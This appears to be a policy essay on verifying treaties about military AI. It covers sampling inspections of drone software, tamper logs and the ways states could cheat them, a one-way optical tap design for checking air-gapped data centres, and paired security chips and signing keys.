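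A fairly low chance of discovery may still deter a state from cheating. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) works through a case in which inspectors check one satellite in ten for nuclear warheads and recognise a warhead 90% of the time. A state that had put five warheads in orbit would face a 37% risk of discovery, which may be enough to deter it, according to the paper. The same risk would probably deter software violations less, because a state could blame a wrong hash on a failed update but could hardly explain away a nuclear warhead on a satellite.

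The formula also assumes that inspectors draw from the whole fleet. Suppose the 340 drones are spread evenly over ten bases and the owner state keeps all 17 altered ones at the same base. Inspectors who visit one base at random and check all 34 drones there have only a 10% chance of finding a violation. They would do much better with 18 checks spread across the country, but they would have to travel to several bases before the owner state could react.

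Inspecting a sample of listed drones gives no information about drones missing from the list. Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but that an earlier International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

### Restoring the software before the inspectors arrive

All these figures depend on an altered drone still being altered when the inspectors open it. To allow for drones that pass the check anyway, the formula needs another term:

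detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − kp)^n

where k is the chance that checking an altered drone reveals the alteration. The Outer Space Treaty paper uses a term like this for the accuracy of its detectors. With 5% of a large fleet altered, the results are:

| Chance that a check exposes an altered drone (k) | 18 checks | 59 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 95% |
| 50% | 37% | 78% |
| 10% | 9% | 26% |
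| 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the owner state has restored the disclosed software on every drone, k is zero and checking more drones adds nothing. Inspectors could open all 340 and find that they all match.

Short notice periods worked for missiles because their owners could not quickly undo a violation. Woolf writes that short notice would make it "extremely difficult" to remove extra warheads and conceal the evidence. A drone's AI model can be replaced much faster. Copying an 8 GB model to a drone at 100 MB a second takes 80 seconds. If technicians need 20 minutes per drone, including opening and closing it, one team can restore 17 drones in under six hours, and five teams can restore all 340 in less than a day.

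Shorter notice would help against an owner state that works this slowly, but a better-prepared state would need no notice. Its crews could keep the undisclosed model on a memory card and insert it just before take-off. The drones in the hangar would then always match the disclosure, and inspectors would find nothing, even on a surprise visit, unless they found the card.

A log preserves evidence of a swap after the swap is over. Suppose that 17 of the 340 drones fly with an undisclosed model for three days in a 90-day period. Without logs, inspectors who arrive unannounced on a random day have a 3.3% chance of coming during those three days. If they then check 18 drones, they have about a 60% chance of picking at least one of the 17, so their overall chance of catching the swap is about 2%. If each drone's log recorded the change, inspectors who check 18 drones at the end of the 90 days have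 about a 60% chance of catching it.

The log has to go back to the previous visit and must have recorded the swap. Hourly measurements can miss a short swap, but a record of memory changes like RATA's could catch it. Inspectors could compare the recorded times with the software updates the owner state had declared. An unexplained change at 04:10 on 12 March would be suspicious even if the drone now held the right files. A model loaded from the memory card would escape this check too, unless the record covered every place from which the drone could load one.

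### What carries over from missiles

Several features of New START would work for drones with little change. The owner state would declare each weapon individually, the inspectors would choose which ones to examine, and a fixed quota would limit the burden on the host. Its covers are also a useful model, because they hid everything except the one fact the treaty was about.

The main difference from missile inspections is that an AI model is much easier to copy than a missile. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. New START dropped this kind of monitoring. Woolf reports that by then Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, so there was less chance that it could hide extra ones. But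 a state can copy a model to 340 drones in a day, with no factory shipments for inspectors to watch.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls New START's small number of structured inspections a "suggestive precedent" for inspecting data centres, where inspectors would count and identify chips. The comparison is sound because chips, like missiles, are physical objects that take a long time to make. It also holds for a drone's airframe and processors, but not for the software on them.

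### Mittelsteadt's proposals

An inspection regime for software needs checks that keep working after the inspectors leave. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, acknowledges that inspections "only offer certainty in the very short term". It proposes limiting what inspectors see during a visit and leaving other checks in place between visits. These mechanisms are meant for a treaty that forbids AI to control certain functions, such as the decision to use force.

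He starts from the fact that a weapon consists of many subsystems and that inspectors need to see only a few. The owner state opens some, which he calls verification zones, and keeps the rest closed. Inspectors must assume that the closed subsystems, which he calls quarantine zones, contain AI.

His example is a drone that must not fire without a human decision. The subsystem that releases the weapons is a verification zone, while fuel management can stay closed. The inspector checks the release subsystem for AI and traces where its commands come from. If a command to fire can come from a quarantine zone, the inspector can't rule out that an AI sent it. If commands can come only from an open zone without AI, the drone passes.

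The owner state could separate the zones physically, by running no wire between them, or with a program that Mittelsteadt calls a verification checkpoint. This program passes commands to the release subsystem only if they come from approved sources. It could be short enough for an inspector to understand, so nobody would have to read the rest of the drone's code. Mittelsteadt also describes a "centaur checkpoint", which might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but not an order to fire.

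The idea can be adapted to an owner state that has disclosed an AI procedure. The checkpoint would accept an order to fire only if it came from the disclosed model, and the inspectors would check the model, the checkpoint and the wiring between them. The owner state could keep its radio and navigation software secret. It could still cheat by feeding the model false images from a subsystem closed to inspectors, so the path from the camera to the model would have to be open to them too.

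Mittelsteadt lists several weaknesses. The parts of existing weapons are often too interconnected to separate, so states would probably have to introduce zones gradually as they design new systems. Sending every command through one point could slow the weapon down, and opening code to inspectors makes the code easier to attack.

If a state refuses to show any software, he suggests looking for AI chips. A release subsystem that has no such chip and no connection to one is probably not under AI control. He calls this method "blunt" and recommends it as a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI, especially the modest models that a small drone needs. If the state has disclosed a model, finding an AI chip proves nothing, since the drone is supposed to have one. Finding two when the state declared one would be a good reason to look further.

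To detect later changes, inspectors would keep a hash of the code they examined and compare it with a new hash at the next visit. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the weapon that occasionally hashes the code and broadcasts the result. That would be remote attestation, and would need a radio link and hardware that the owner could not corrupt.

Mittelsteadt's most unusual proposal is to monitor the radiation that electronics give off, known as Van Eck radiation. A sensor attached to the drone would learn the patterns that the approved code produces and report any others. He cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that detected malware in this way more than 99% of the time. The method wouldn't require access to the code, but he notes that the radiation can reveal a system's functions and even the code it processes, so the owner state would have to ensure that the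 sensor reported only changes.

The 99% figure is weaker evidence for a drone than it appears. Malware adds instructions the device would not otherwise run. An owner state could instead replace the disclosed weights with others of the same size. The drone would then carry out almost the same sequence of operations, so its radiation would probably change much less. Mittelsteadt says researchers still need to study how well the method works on machine learning models. He adds that chips radiate differently as they age, and that power lines and jamming equipment could interfere, which is a serious problem for a weapon used in war.

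False alarms could also overwhelm the inspectors. Suppose each of the 340 drones flies for an hour a day, and its sensor makes one comparison a minute and wrongly reports a change once in 10,000 comparisons. The fleet would make 20,400 comparisons a day and produce about two false alarms, each of which might require a visit.

Past treaties offer some support for combining visits with continuous checks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and recommend continuous monitoring as the main layer for an AI treaty, with inspections as a backstop. They found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Two rivals checking each other's drones would belong to the second group, which has mostly gone without remote monitoring. They also warn that AI changes on a cycle of 6 to 24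 months, so the inspection procedures would need continual revision.

### Where Altmann and Mittelsteadt disagree

Altmann considers it "practically excluded" to confirm in advance that a weapon cannot attack autonomously. Gubrud and Altmann pointed out in 2013 that a weapon might already be able to find and track targets by itself and need only a software switch to start attacking them. Kallenborn similarly writes that autonomy may be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon. Gubrud adds that even clearly written code can be hard to interpret, and that a state could deliberately obscure it.

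Mittelsteadt cites Gubrud as an example of the view that inspectors would need access to all of a weapon's software, and replies that they need only the parts that can reach the trigger. This answers the point about complexity fairly well if the zones are separate. It doesn't resolve the objection about later changes, which Mittelsteadt accepts and tries to address with hashes and sensors.

Altmann and Mittelsteadt also set different standards for verification. Altmann asks whether an inspection can establish what a weapon is unable to do. Mittelsteadt assumes that a determined state with enough resources could deceive the inspectors, and borrows a more modest standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who considered verification effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Mittelsteadt adds that a check which falls short of this can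 still discourage cheating. By that reasoning, a 60% chance of detection may be worth having even though it fails Altmann's test.

Altmann expects armed forces to reject software inspections as far too intrusive, but Mittelsteadt expects them to open a few subsystems if they can first keep their secret technology out of those subsystems. Neither has evidence from a negotiation, since no states have tried to agree on such inspections.

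Their practical proposals are more alike than this suggests, because Altmann's glass boxes and Mittelsteadt's sensors would both stay on weapons between visits, in the owner state's hands for months at a time. If a state can corrupt one without leaving traces, it can probably do the same to the other. The main difference is that the glass box records attacks, while the sensor monitors the software for changes.

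Altmann has the stronger argument for now on the question he poses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent, and attempts to explain a model from its internal workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers several ways to show that an AI system will behave as agreed, for example that it won't launch a first strike, and finds none technologically mature. All of them also require confidence that the model in use is the one its developers trained.

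If the owner state has disclosed its software, the foreign verifier only has to check that the installed version matches the disclosed one, which is easier because it can be done by comparing hashes. But Altmann objects that the owner could upload a modified version soon after the visit, and this objection applies just as strongly to disclosed software.

Even a drone whose software never changes can behave in two ways if the disclosed program contains the switch that Gubrud and Altmann describe. If the switch is a line in the settings file, a hash that covers the settings will show that somebody has flipped it. If an operator flips it by radio during a mission, the hash stays the same, and only a record of the commands the drone received could show the change.

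## How could an air-gapped data centre be checked without connecting it?

A data centre is easier to monitor than a drone because it stays in one place and has steady power, so equipment that inspectors install can keep recording after they leave. Suppose the owner state's officers send images to a disclosed AI model there, and the model returns lists of suggested targets. The foreign verifier wants proof that the lists came from that model, but the owner state doesn't want any foreigner to see the images or the lists.

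In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Naci Cankaya proposes a way to check a data centre using cables to the outside that each carry light in only one direction. Only hashes and short verdicts leave the site. A site whose rules forbid even these cables would have to send the same information out by hand. The paper is a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Cankaya invites engineers and arms control experts to find its mistakes.

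### One request from start to finish

The system records everything as it happens, and the verifier checks a random sample afterwards. A single request would go through these steps:

1. An officer's request reaches a group of AI servers over the only network cable that serves them. The model's answer leaves over the same cable.
2. An optical splitter sends a copy of everything on the cable to a tap, a small device that the verifier trusts.
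3. The tap cuts the traffic into slices and hashes each one. It runs no software and can't tell where the request begins or ends.
4. The owner state, which has its own copy of the traffic, computes the same hashes. If they match, its gateway passes the tap's hashes on to the verifier.
5. The owner state stores the traffic and keeps a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request.
6. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends in its choice.
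7. The owner state feeds the matching traffic into a sealed room inside the data centre, with the model and the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
8. The room holds computers from the owner state, the verifier and a third party. Each one hashes the traffic to confirm that it is the original, runs the model again and compares the result with the recorded answer.
9. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room and both states receive it.

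If the owner state can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check. A wrong answer from the repeated calculation is harder to interpret, because the owner may have run a different model, recorded the wrong settings or had a hardware fault. If the computers in the sealed room disagree, no verdict is sent out, and the two states have to find out why. Cankaya wants the states to test the system beforehand, so that they know what ordinary faults look like, and to agree on an investigation procedure, but he doesn't specify what it should contain.

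### Splitters, one-way links and guards

Cankaya doesn't expect rival states to agree on a chip that both trust. In his design, each state relies on its own computers, and the only parts both have to trust are simple optical ones.

An optical splitter can give one side an identical copy of every message the other side's device sends. The simplest kind consists of glass fibres with their cores fused together, so that light in one passes into the others. It has no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

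Ordinary network connectors contain both a laser and a light detector. To make a link one-way, Cankaya would leave the detector out of the sending end and the laser out of the receiving end. The owner state can also put splitters on the line to watch for light travelling the wrong way.

The outgoing link needs more protection, because the tap could send correct hashes and still hide a message in the colour or timing of the light. The owner state's gateway removes such messages by converting the light to electrical signals and resending the bits with its own laser, on its own schedule. The verifier may then suspect the gateway of altering the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the tap for comparison. The tap sends no timestamps, since their last digits could also hide data, so each side records when a hash arrives.

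The sealed room could be as small as three racks of servers. Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for either state to vouch for. Cankaya's solution is to have a small trusted computer send the inputs to these chips and compare their answer with the one the owner state recorded. The computer never shows the chips the recorded answer, so a corrupted chip can't fake a match.

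All this depends on physical security. Guards, cameras and sensors would monitor the outer perimeter, the tap cabling, and everyone who enters and what they touch. Inspectors would occasionally remove a randomly chosen optical part and take it to a laboratory.

Computers also leak information through radio waves, sound and faint signals on their power lines. The owner state could use such a leak to send results out of its servers without going through the tap, and the verifier could use one to steal secrets through its computer in the sealed room. Metal enclosures and power-line filters weaken the signals, and jammers mask them with noise. For the owner's servers, Cankaya considers keeping the leak below kilobits per second much more achievable than stopping it entirely, and he argues that a low limit can make undisclosed AI work impractical.

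That argument is convincing for a secret project to train a large model, which has to move a lot of data. It is weaker for military decisions, which can be very short. A leak of one kilobit per second could carry 20 target positions every second, at 49 bits each. The owner state would still have to send images in, but it could do so openly in requests that looked routine.

### Why the data stays in the building

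The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a similar check at a neutral data centre that both states had inspected. The owner state would send its data there in encrypted form, whereas under Cankaya's plan, confidential data never leaves the owner's site, even encrypted.

An encrypted file still contains the secret. A rival that obtains a copy can store it and decrypt it later, after stealing the key or getting a computer powerful enough to break the encryption. The Oxford report warns of such "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks with quantum computers. A hash is safer because it doesn't contain the data, though short, predictable messages would still need a salt to prevent guessing.

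If the sealed room is on site, the verifier's computer has to work inside a building that its rival controls. Every data centre also needs its own room, and each one is another place where secrets could leak. Cankaya recognises that a few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but they would require a secure way to move the data.

### What 300 clean checks prove

Inspectors who check drones want to know how likely they are to find a violation. The same formula can be turned round to show what a clean result means. If a share p of the records break the rules and every check of a bad record exposes it, n random checks all come back clean with probability

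(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that n checks all come back clean falls to 5% when the share of records that break the rules, p, is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 1% of the records broke the rules, 300 checks would all come back clean only about 5% of the time, so 300 clean checks let the verifier say with 95% confidence that violations make up less than about 1% of the records.

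The middle column of the table gives Cankaya's figures. The last column applies them to a facility that handles a million requests a day, counting each request as one record.

| Random checks, all clean | Violations are below (95% confidence) | Violations that could remain in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

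The bound doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so a large one needs no more checks than a small one. Clean results can also be combined across days. If 300 checks a day for 30 days all come back clean, the 9,000 results put the month's average share of bad records below about 0.03%. If checks detect only half of the bad records they examine, every bound doubles.

But these limits apply only to the share of requests that go to an undisclosed model, and a single military decision can matter more than thousands of routine ones. If one request in a million asks such a model whether to launch a missile, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of picking it. The verifier could ask to check every request that the manifest labels as a strike decision, but the owner state writes the labels. Random checks would test whether the labels are generally accurate, but would probably miss a single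 false one.

Cankaya answers that the system only has to deter a state that wants to hide its cheating. Such a state has to evade every check, because being caught once is enough to expose it. This is a strong deterrent to a violation that goes on for months, but a much weaker one to a state that plans to cheat once, at the start of a war.

### What has to be true, and what engineers have tested

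The sampling bound applies only to what the taps record. Cankaya assumes that the servers can communicate only through tapped cables, so every workload leaves a trace. An owner state could break this assumption by installing a hidden radio or having a technician carry a drive out.

A data centre could also run undisclosed work in spare memory and keep the results for later. The verifier could make this harder by occasionally filling the servers' memory with random data, as inspectors might do with a drone. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole group of servers, and hours for the disks. The verifier would then ask for random pieces of the data and time the answers to check whether a server was fetching them from a neighbour. Reading local memory takes roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching from another server takes one to two microseconds.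 As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can detect the difference.

Besides requests and answers, the cable carries remote logins, file transfers and messages that coordinate the servers, and any unexplained traffic could hide undisclosed work. Cankaya would like the owner state to be able to reproduce all or nearly all outgoing traffic from the incoming traffic, but asks his readers how feasible that is.

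Finally, the sealed room has to reproduce the model's answers, so the owner state would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment.

Engineers have tested some of the parts:

- **Exact replay.** Cankaya's own emulator imitates the rounding of AI chips in software, and he has demonstrated it on Qwen3 4B, a small language model. He describes it as a proof of concept that he did not optimise for speed.
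- **Network traffic.** He reports that a custom networking program can produce identical traffic on every run, and cites research awaiting publication.
- **Memory wiping.** Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has run first experiments, which Cankaya calls early-stage.
- **Taps.** Amodo has compared tap designs and is studying whether splitters work on the fastest links inside data centres. On those links the signal has little light to spare.
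- **Filtering.** Researchers at Rice University built a high-speed filter for hidden messages in network traffic from a programmable switch. A treaty would probably need one with fixed circuits, which nobody has made.

The replay result is the most useful for checking a disclosed model, because it removes the owner state's main excuse for a mismatch. It doesn't show that the method would be fast enough for a much larger model, though replaying only a small sample leaves plenty of time even if replay is slow. The complete system is still only a proposal, and Cankaya lists basic unresolved questions, such as how to install the equipment securely and supply it with power.

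### Inside a classified facility

A classified data centre has an advantage over a commercial one because it may already have shielded rooms and filtered power lines to keep out spies. Cankaya rejects the existing standards for such rooms because workers assemble and test the filters mostly by hand, which is too slow for thousands of commercial sites. Manual work would be acceptable for a handful of military buildings, though.

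Keeping the location secret is a more serious problem. The verifier can't post guards, inspectors or perimeter sensors at a building it isn't allowed to find, and an enemy who found the building could attack it. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers putting the servers in standard shipping containers. Both states would inspect and seal each container, and the owner state would then move it to a secret place. Sensors inside would report whether anyone had opened it, and the reports would travel through the owner's network so that they didn't reveal where it was.

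The Oxford report calls this idea "highly speculative" and describes an attack on it. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, see exactly when each container's sensors reacted, and work out the containers' positions from a few such events. Repairs would also be awkward, since a container with broken chips would have to go back for another joint inspection. A more basic problem is that the plan protects the location by giving up the air gap, since the verifier has to receive an almost continuous signal. If the signal stops, the owner state has to bring the container in.

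A state could also leave a data centre off its list. Checks cover only the sites it declares, so clean results would not rule out a hidden one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 advanced AI chips need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and judges that a state could hide a cluster of that size. US naval reactors each produce more than that, from tens to hundreds of megawatts. A targeting model might need far fewer than 5,000 chips.

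#### Classified requests on a foreign computer

In the sealed room, the verifier's computer reads real requests, which at a military site might contain satellite images, the names of agents or plans for an attack. The owner state also has to store these requests until the verifier can no longer ask for them, which would create an archive that its own security officers would rather delete.

Even a truthful verdict can reveal sensitive information. The Oxford report gives the example of a verifier that learns of a weakness by testing whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. This matters less if the owner state has already handed over the model, because the verifier can run the same test on its own computers. The room is then needed only to check whether the disclosed model produced the recorded output.

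The danger returns if the treaty also bans certain uses of the model and the verifier brings its own program to search requests for them. The program could secretly search for something else, such as the name of a port. If it gave a separate verdict on each of 300 requests a day, it could leak up to 300 bits daily, and 49 are enough to encode a position. One verdict for the whole batch would cut this to a single bit, but the verifier would not learn which request had failed. The verifier could also rig its computer to signal by breaking down, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults, beyond which the two states would investigate.

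Once the computer has read classified data, it can never go back to the verifier. The verifier would want to take it apart to check whether the owner state had tampered with it, but the owner state would want to shred it. Random selection among identical copies, as proposed for nuclear inspectors' instruments, would not detect tampering after installation.

With a zero-knowledge proof, no foreign computer would have to run the requests again. Such a proof shows mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, and a verifier can check it without learning the private inputs. The owner state would produce it on its own chips, although the tap would still have to read the traffic. Cankaya keeps this as a fallback until the technique matures. He cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, three chips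 could produce more than 300 proofs a day, enough for the 1% bound.

The usual proof systems require the model's structure to be public, which is no obstacle if the owner state has disclosed it. The remaining difficulty is rounding. Unlike AI chips, these proofs work with whole numbers, so the proof and the original calculation can give slightly different answers. Nobody has yet shown how to reproduce a chip's rounding efficiently inside a proof.

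#### What the number of hashes reveals

The tap produces more hashes when the servers are busier, so the number of hashes reveals activity just as the times in a glass box do. A targeting centre that normally handles a million requests a day might handle three million a day before an attack.

The owner state can hide the change by adding dummy requests until every day shows three million. On a normal day, two-thirds of the records would then be dummies, and 300 random checks would reach only about 100 real requests. The bound on violations among the real requests would rise from 1% to 3%, and the verifier would need 900 checks to bring it back to 1%. The number of dummies found would also have to be kept out of the verdict, or the rival could use it to estimate the number of real requests.

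### Carrying the commitments out by hand

If a site's rules forbid any cable to the outside, people can carry the hashes out and the challenges in. The tap and the sealed room could stay the same, but carrying data by hand changes how much the verifier receives and how soon.

A million hashes take up 32 MB, which fits easily on a disc. The owner state should compare every hash with its own calculation, then write the hashes to its own blank disc. That way, no foreign media has to enter the building, and the file has no room for a hidden message.

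Paper can carry less data, but a hash tree reduces the day's million hashes to a single root. The tap would sign the root so that the owner state couldn't change it on the way out. With a 3,072-bit RSA signature, which leaves no room for a hidden message, the entire entry is 832 letters and digits. The owner state can check these and print them on its own printer.

Inspectors would visit later to choose the sample. A hundred rolls of a die in front of both sides give about 258 random bits, which a public formula can turn into 300 record numbers. For each number, the owner state would feed the record's stored traffic into the sealed room, along with the 20 hashes that connect it to the root.

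| | One-way light links | Disc | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier receives | Every hash | Every hash | One signed root a day |
| When it arrives | Within seconds or minutes | With the next courier | With the next courier |
| What the rival can learn from it | How busy the servers are, almost as it happens | How busy they were | Almost nothing until the inspectors ask how many records there are |
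| How long the owner state could tamper with the tap unnoticed | Minutes, if it can also forge the hashes that follow | Until the courier leaves | Until the courier leaves |

The last row shows the main weakness of the manual versions. With a live link, the verifier would notice within minutes if the hashes stopped, but a weekly courier gives the owner state a week to break into the tap, replace inconvenient hashes and sign a new root. The verifier also loses its independent record of time, because Cankaya's tap doesn't send timestamps and a week of hashes would arrive together. An inspector who lived on site could restore some of this by copying the latest 64-character root from the tap's display into a notebook every hour, which would be tedious but possible.

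Getting the verdict out could be just as simple. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that a person inside an isolated facility could send one bit to the outside with a flag that observers watch from a distance. This person would be an assessor whom the two states might call in if automatic checks gave an unclear result. Microsoft and Huawei have set some precedent for this kind of inspection by letting governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms.

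Assessors' memories can't be wiped, so the Oxford report considers banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards, or in extreme cases having them live in an isolated place, though it considers isolation unworkable in most situations. It also finds it unclear how to reliably verify an air-gapped facility, since the equipment that monitors the building has to report to somebody. In a manual system, regular visits partly solve this, but between visits an alarm can reach only the people already on the site.

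### Keeping AI away from military secrets

Published proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly try to avoid inspecting military sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. It says that inspections of buildings that run classified networks would probably meet political resistance, and that rerunning workloads is much more invasive than watching the chips with cameras. Cameras can show that nobody has moved the chips, but not which model they are running.

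The Oxford report similarly advises states to keep AI servers apart from new weapons, because an inspector may learn a lot from walking past the weapons but very little from walking past the servers. This is sensible for commercial AI and costs little if states plan for it before they build. It helps less with a data centre that exists to choose targets, because its secrets are in the requests it receives and would move with it.

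The same report doubts that states would accept a commitment to every byte that military hardware processes, and suggests that less detailed information could still reassure a rival. For example, states could train their models only in large, known data centres and use hidden containers only to run them. The verifier would then know how the models were made but not what the armed forces did with them. The report also suggests that whistleblower programmes could work in open fields such as academic research, but doubts that they would work for militaries or secret government projects.

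*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Its examples of rules that states might verify include limits on models that specialise in military work, but it notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. A model that picks out vehicles in drone images, for example, could fall well below the report's threshold. The report suggests that network taps might be able to check even small uses of the most advanced models, but says that many of the technologies it discusses have yet to be built or stress-tested.

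Another option is to exempt some sites at first and reduce the exemptions over time. The Oxford report warns that the number and size of the exemptions may reveal how much of a state's computing power goes to military AI. If an owner state exempted its targeting centre, the rival would learn the centre's rough size but not which model it ran.

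## Whose hardware and keys could both states trust?

Guards and cameras can protect a verifier's equipment in a data centre, but a drone has neither. Its self-measurement log is only as reliable as the key that signs it, and the owner state holds the hardware containing that key for months. A foreign verifier would want to know who designed the chip, who made it, who put the key in it, and whether anyone can examine it afterwards. If the rival state had any part in this work, the owner state has to ask the same questions, because the chip could contain a hidden transmitter or a fault that the rival can trigger.

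The most detailed proposals come from three 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which the British research funding agency ARIA commissioned. In the basic design, which Petrie and colleagues describe, an AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". This processor observes the data going in and out and signs statements about it. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its signing key. The reports focus on data centres, but on a drone the guarantee processor would measure the software and sign the log.

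### Who designs the chip

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare three ways for rival states to agree on a design: adopt an existing one, develop a new one together, or combine parts from each side.

Adopting a commercial security chip would be quickest, but manufacturers design these chips for customers whose adversaries are weaker than a state, and rush to release them ahead of competitors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security hardware. In 2025, researchers showed that physical access can defeat commercial attestation hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, concludes that this hardware needs further protection, such as an enclosure that prevents or at least records physical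 attacks.

Some existing designs, such as OpenTitan, are open source, so both states could read them. Either state might still miss a flaw that the designers planted. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

If the two states design the chip together, each has to justify its choices to the other, which makes it harder to hide a deliberate flaw. Engineers can prove mathematically that a small chip's logic does what it should, but they can't do the same for physical defences, so Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure most needs joint work. But a state could also use the joint work to introduce a weakness. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a state that steers the design towards an enclosure vulnerable to one particular laser attack, which it could use on its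 own devices years later.

Aarne and Petrie's remaining option is for each side to supply a chip that does the same job, and for the device to lock unless the two agree. Applied to a drone's log, this could work as follows:

1. Both chips hash the drone's software, weights and settings, each through its own connection to the memory.
2. They compare their results.
3. Each chip signs the record with its own key.
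4. The verifier accepts the record only if it carries both signatures.

Even if the owner state copied the key from its own chip, it couldn't forge the signature of its rival's chip. The rival couldn't invent a record to accuse the owner either, because it would lack the owner's signature. Each chip needs its own connection because, if the rival's chip received its data through the owner's chip, the owner's chip could send it a clean copy instead of the real data.

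If the chips disagree, the drone should mark the record as disputed and keep flying. Locking the device is reasonable in a data centre, but on a weapon it would let the rival ground the fleet by building a chip that disagrees on command. The chips also need an enclosure that both states trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two enclosures, one made by each state, or having each state make the enclosures for the other's devices. The rival would then have good reason to build its enclosure well, because the owner state would have to defeat it to cheat.

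Of the three options, paired chips seem best suited to two hostile states, because neither has to trust the other's chip. They cost more, but Aarne and Petrie think that raising the cost of security hardware from 5% to 10% of an AI chip's price would not rule them out.

### Who makes it

An honest design doesn't help if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie would station representatives of each side in the factory, send chips to randomly chosen testing sites, and possibly lock the machines so that they can't switch to another design without permission. Inspectors would then take a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000, and test them thoroughly. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be

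1 − (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Aarne and Petrie had AI chips in mind, which manufacturers produce by the million. A drone fleet is much smaller. If all 340 of the owner state's drones had compromised chips, sampling at this rate would have only a 29% chance of catching at least one. If only 17 did, the chance would be less than 2%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 17, inspectors would need to test about one chip in six. The most thorough test destroys the chip, because technicians strip off its layers and scan each one with an electron microscope. Simple security chips are probably cheap enough for the states to order extra ones to test.

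Scanning shows whether a chip matches its plans, but inspectors still have to establish that the plans contain no backdoor. They also need to scan the memory that holds the start-up program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that this program takes part in measuring itself, so a malicious version could hide its own changes.

These percentages assume that testing a compromised chip always reveals the flaw. Cankaya cites researchers who created a hidden flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon but not the layout. The change was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. If testing a compromised chip revealed the flaw one time in ten, the 63% would fall to about 10%.

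### Who holds the keys

A manufacturer that generates the signing keys and loads them into the chips can keep copies, and with a copy the owner state could forge any log. It is safer for each chip to generate its own key pair and reveal only the public key. But a designer who can predict the output of the chip's random number generator can work out the private key. Each state could feed a secret random number into the chip at a joint ceremony, so that the key pair depended on both numbers. A rigged chip could ignore them, so the inspectors would still need to take chips apart.

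Each drone should have its own key. If the whole fleet shared one, anyone who extracted it from a single drone could forge logs for all 340. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each party that monitors production should publish its own table of devices and their public keys, so that others can check that the tables match. Two rival states could instead keep matching private tables, listing each drone's serial number, its public key and whether that key is still valid. The owner state couldn't pass off a chip it had made in secret, because the rival's table wouldn't contain the chip's key.

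When a drone is lost, its owner has to revoke the drone's key by telling the verifier to stop accepting it, which reveals the loss. If the owner state revoked 12 keys in a week, the rival would learn that 12 drones were gone, including any that had crashed out of its sight. The owner could hide the timing by reporting losses once a month, but whoever had recovered a drone could use its key until then. A rule against relying on records signed after a drone's last confirmed contact would limit the damage.

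The chip's designer normally holds another key, which authorises new firmware for every chip it has sold. An owner state with influence over the designer could use this key to install firmware that signs false measurements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that the key would have to be revocable. The two states could revoke it before the drones enter service and make the chips accept only updates that both states have signed.

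### Sealing the device and still being able to inspect it

The enclosure has to protect the key from people with unsupervised physical access to the drone. There are three main types of enclosure, and each has drawbacks on a drone.

| Type of enclosure | What happens when someone breaks in | Drawback on a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | The damage stays visible for an inspector to find | Nobody may look for months, and ordinary wear can resemble tampering |
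| Tamper-responsive | Sensors detect the break-in and the device erases its key | The sensors need a battery, even when the drone is in storage |
| Key derived from the enclosure | The enclosure's electrical properties change, so the device can't recreate its key | Heat, vibration or a hard landing might change those properties too |

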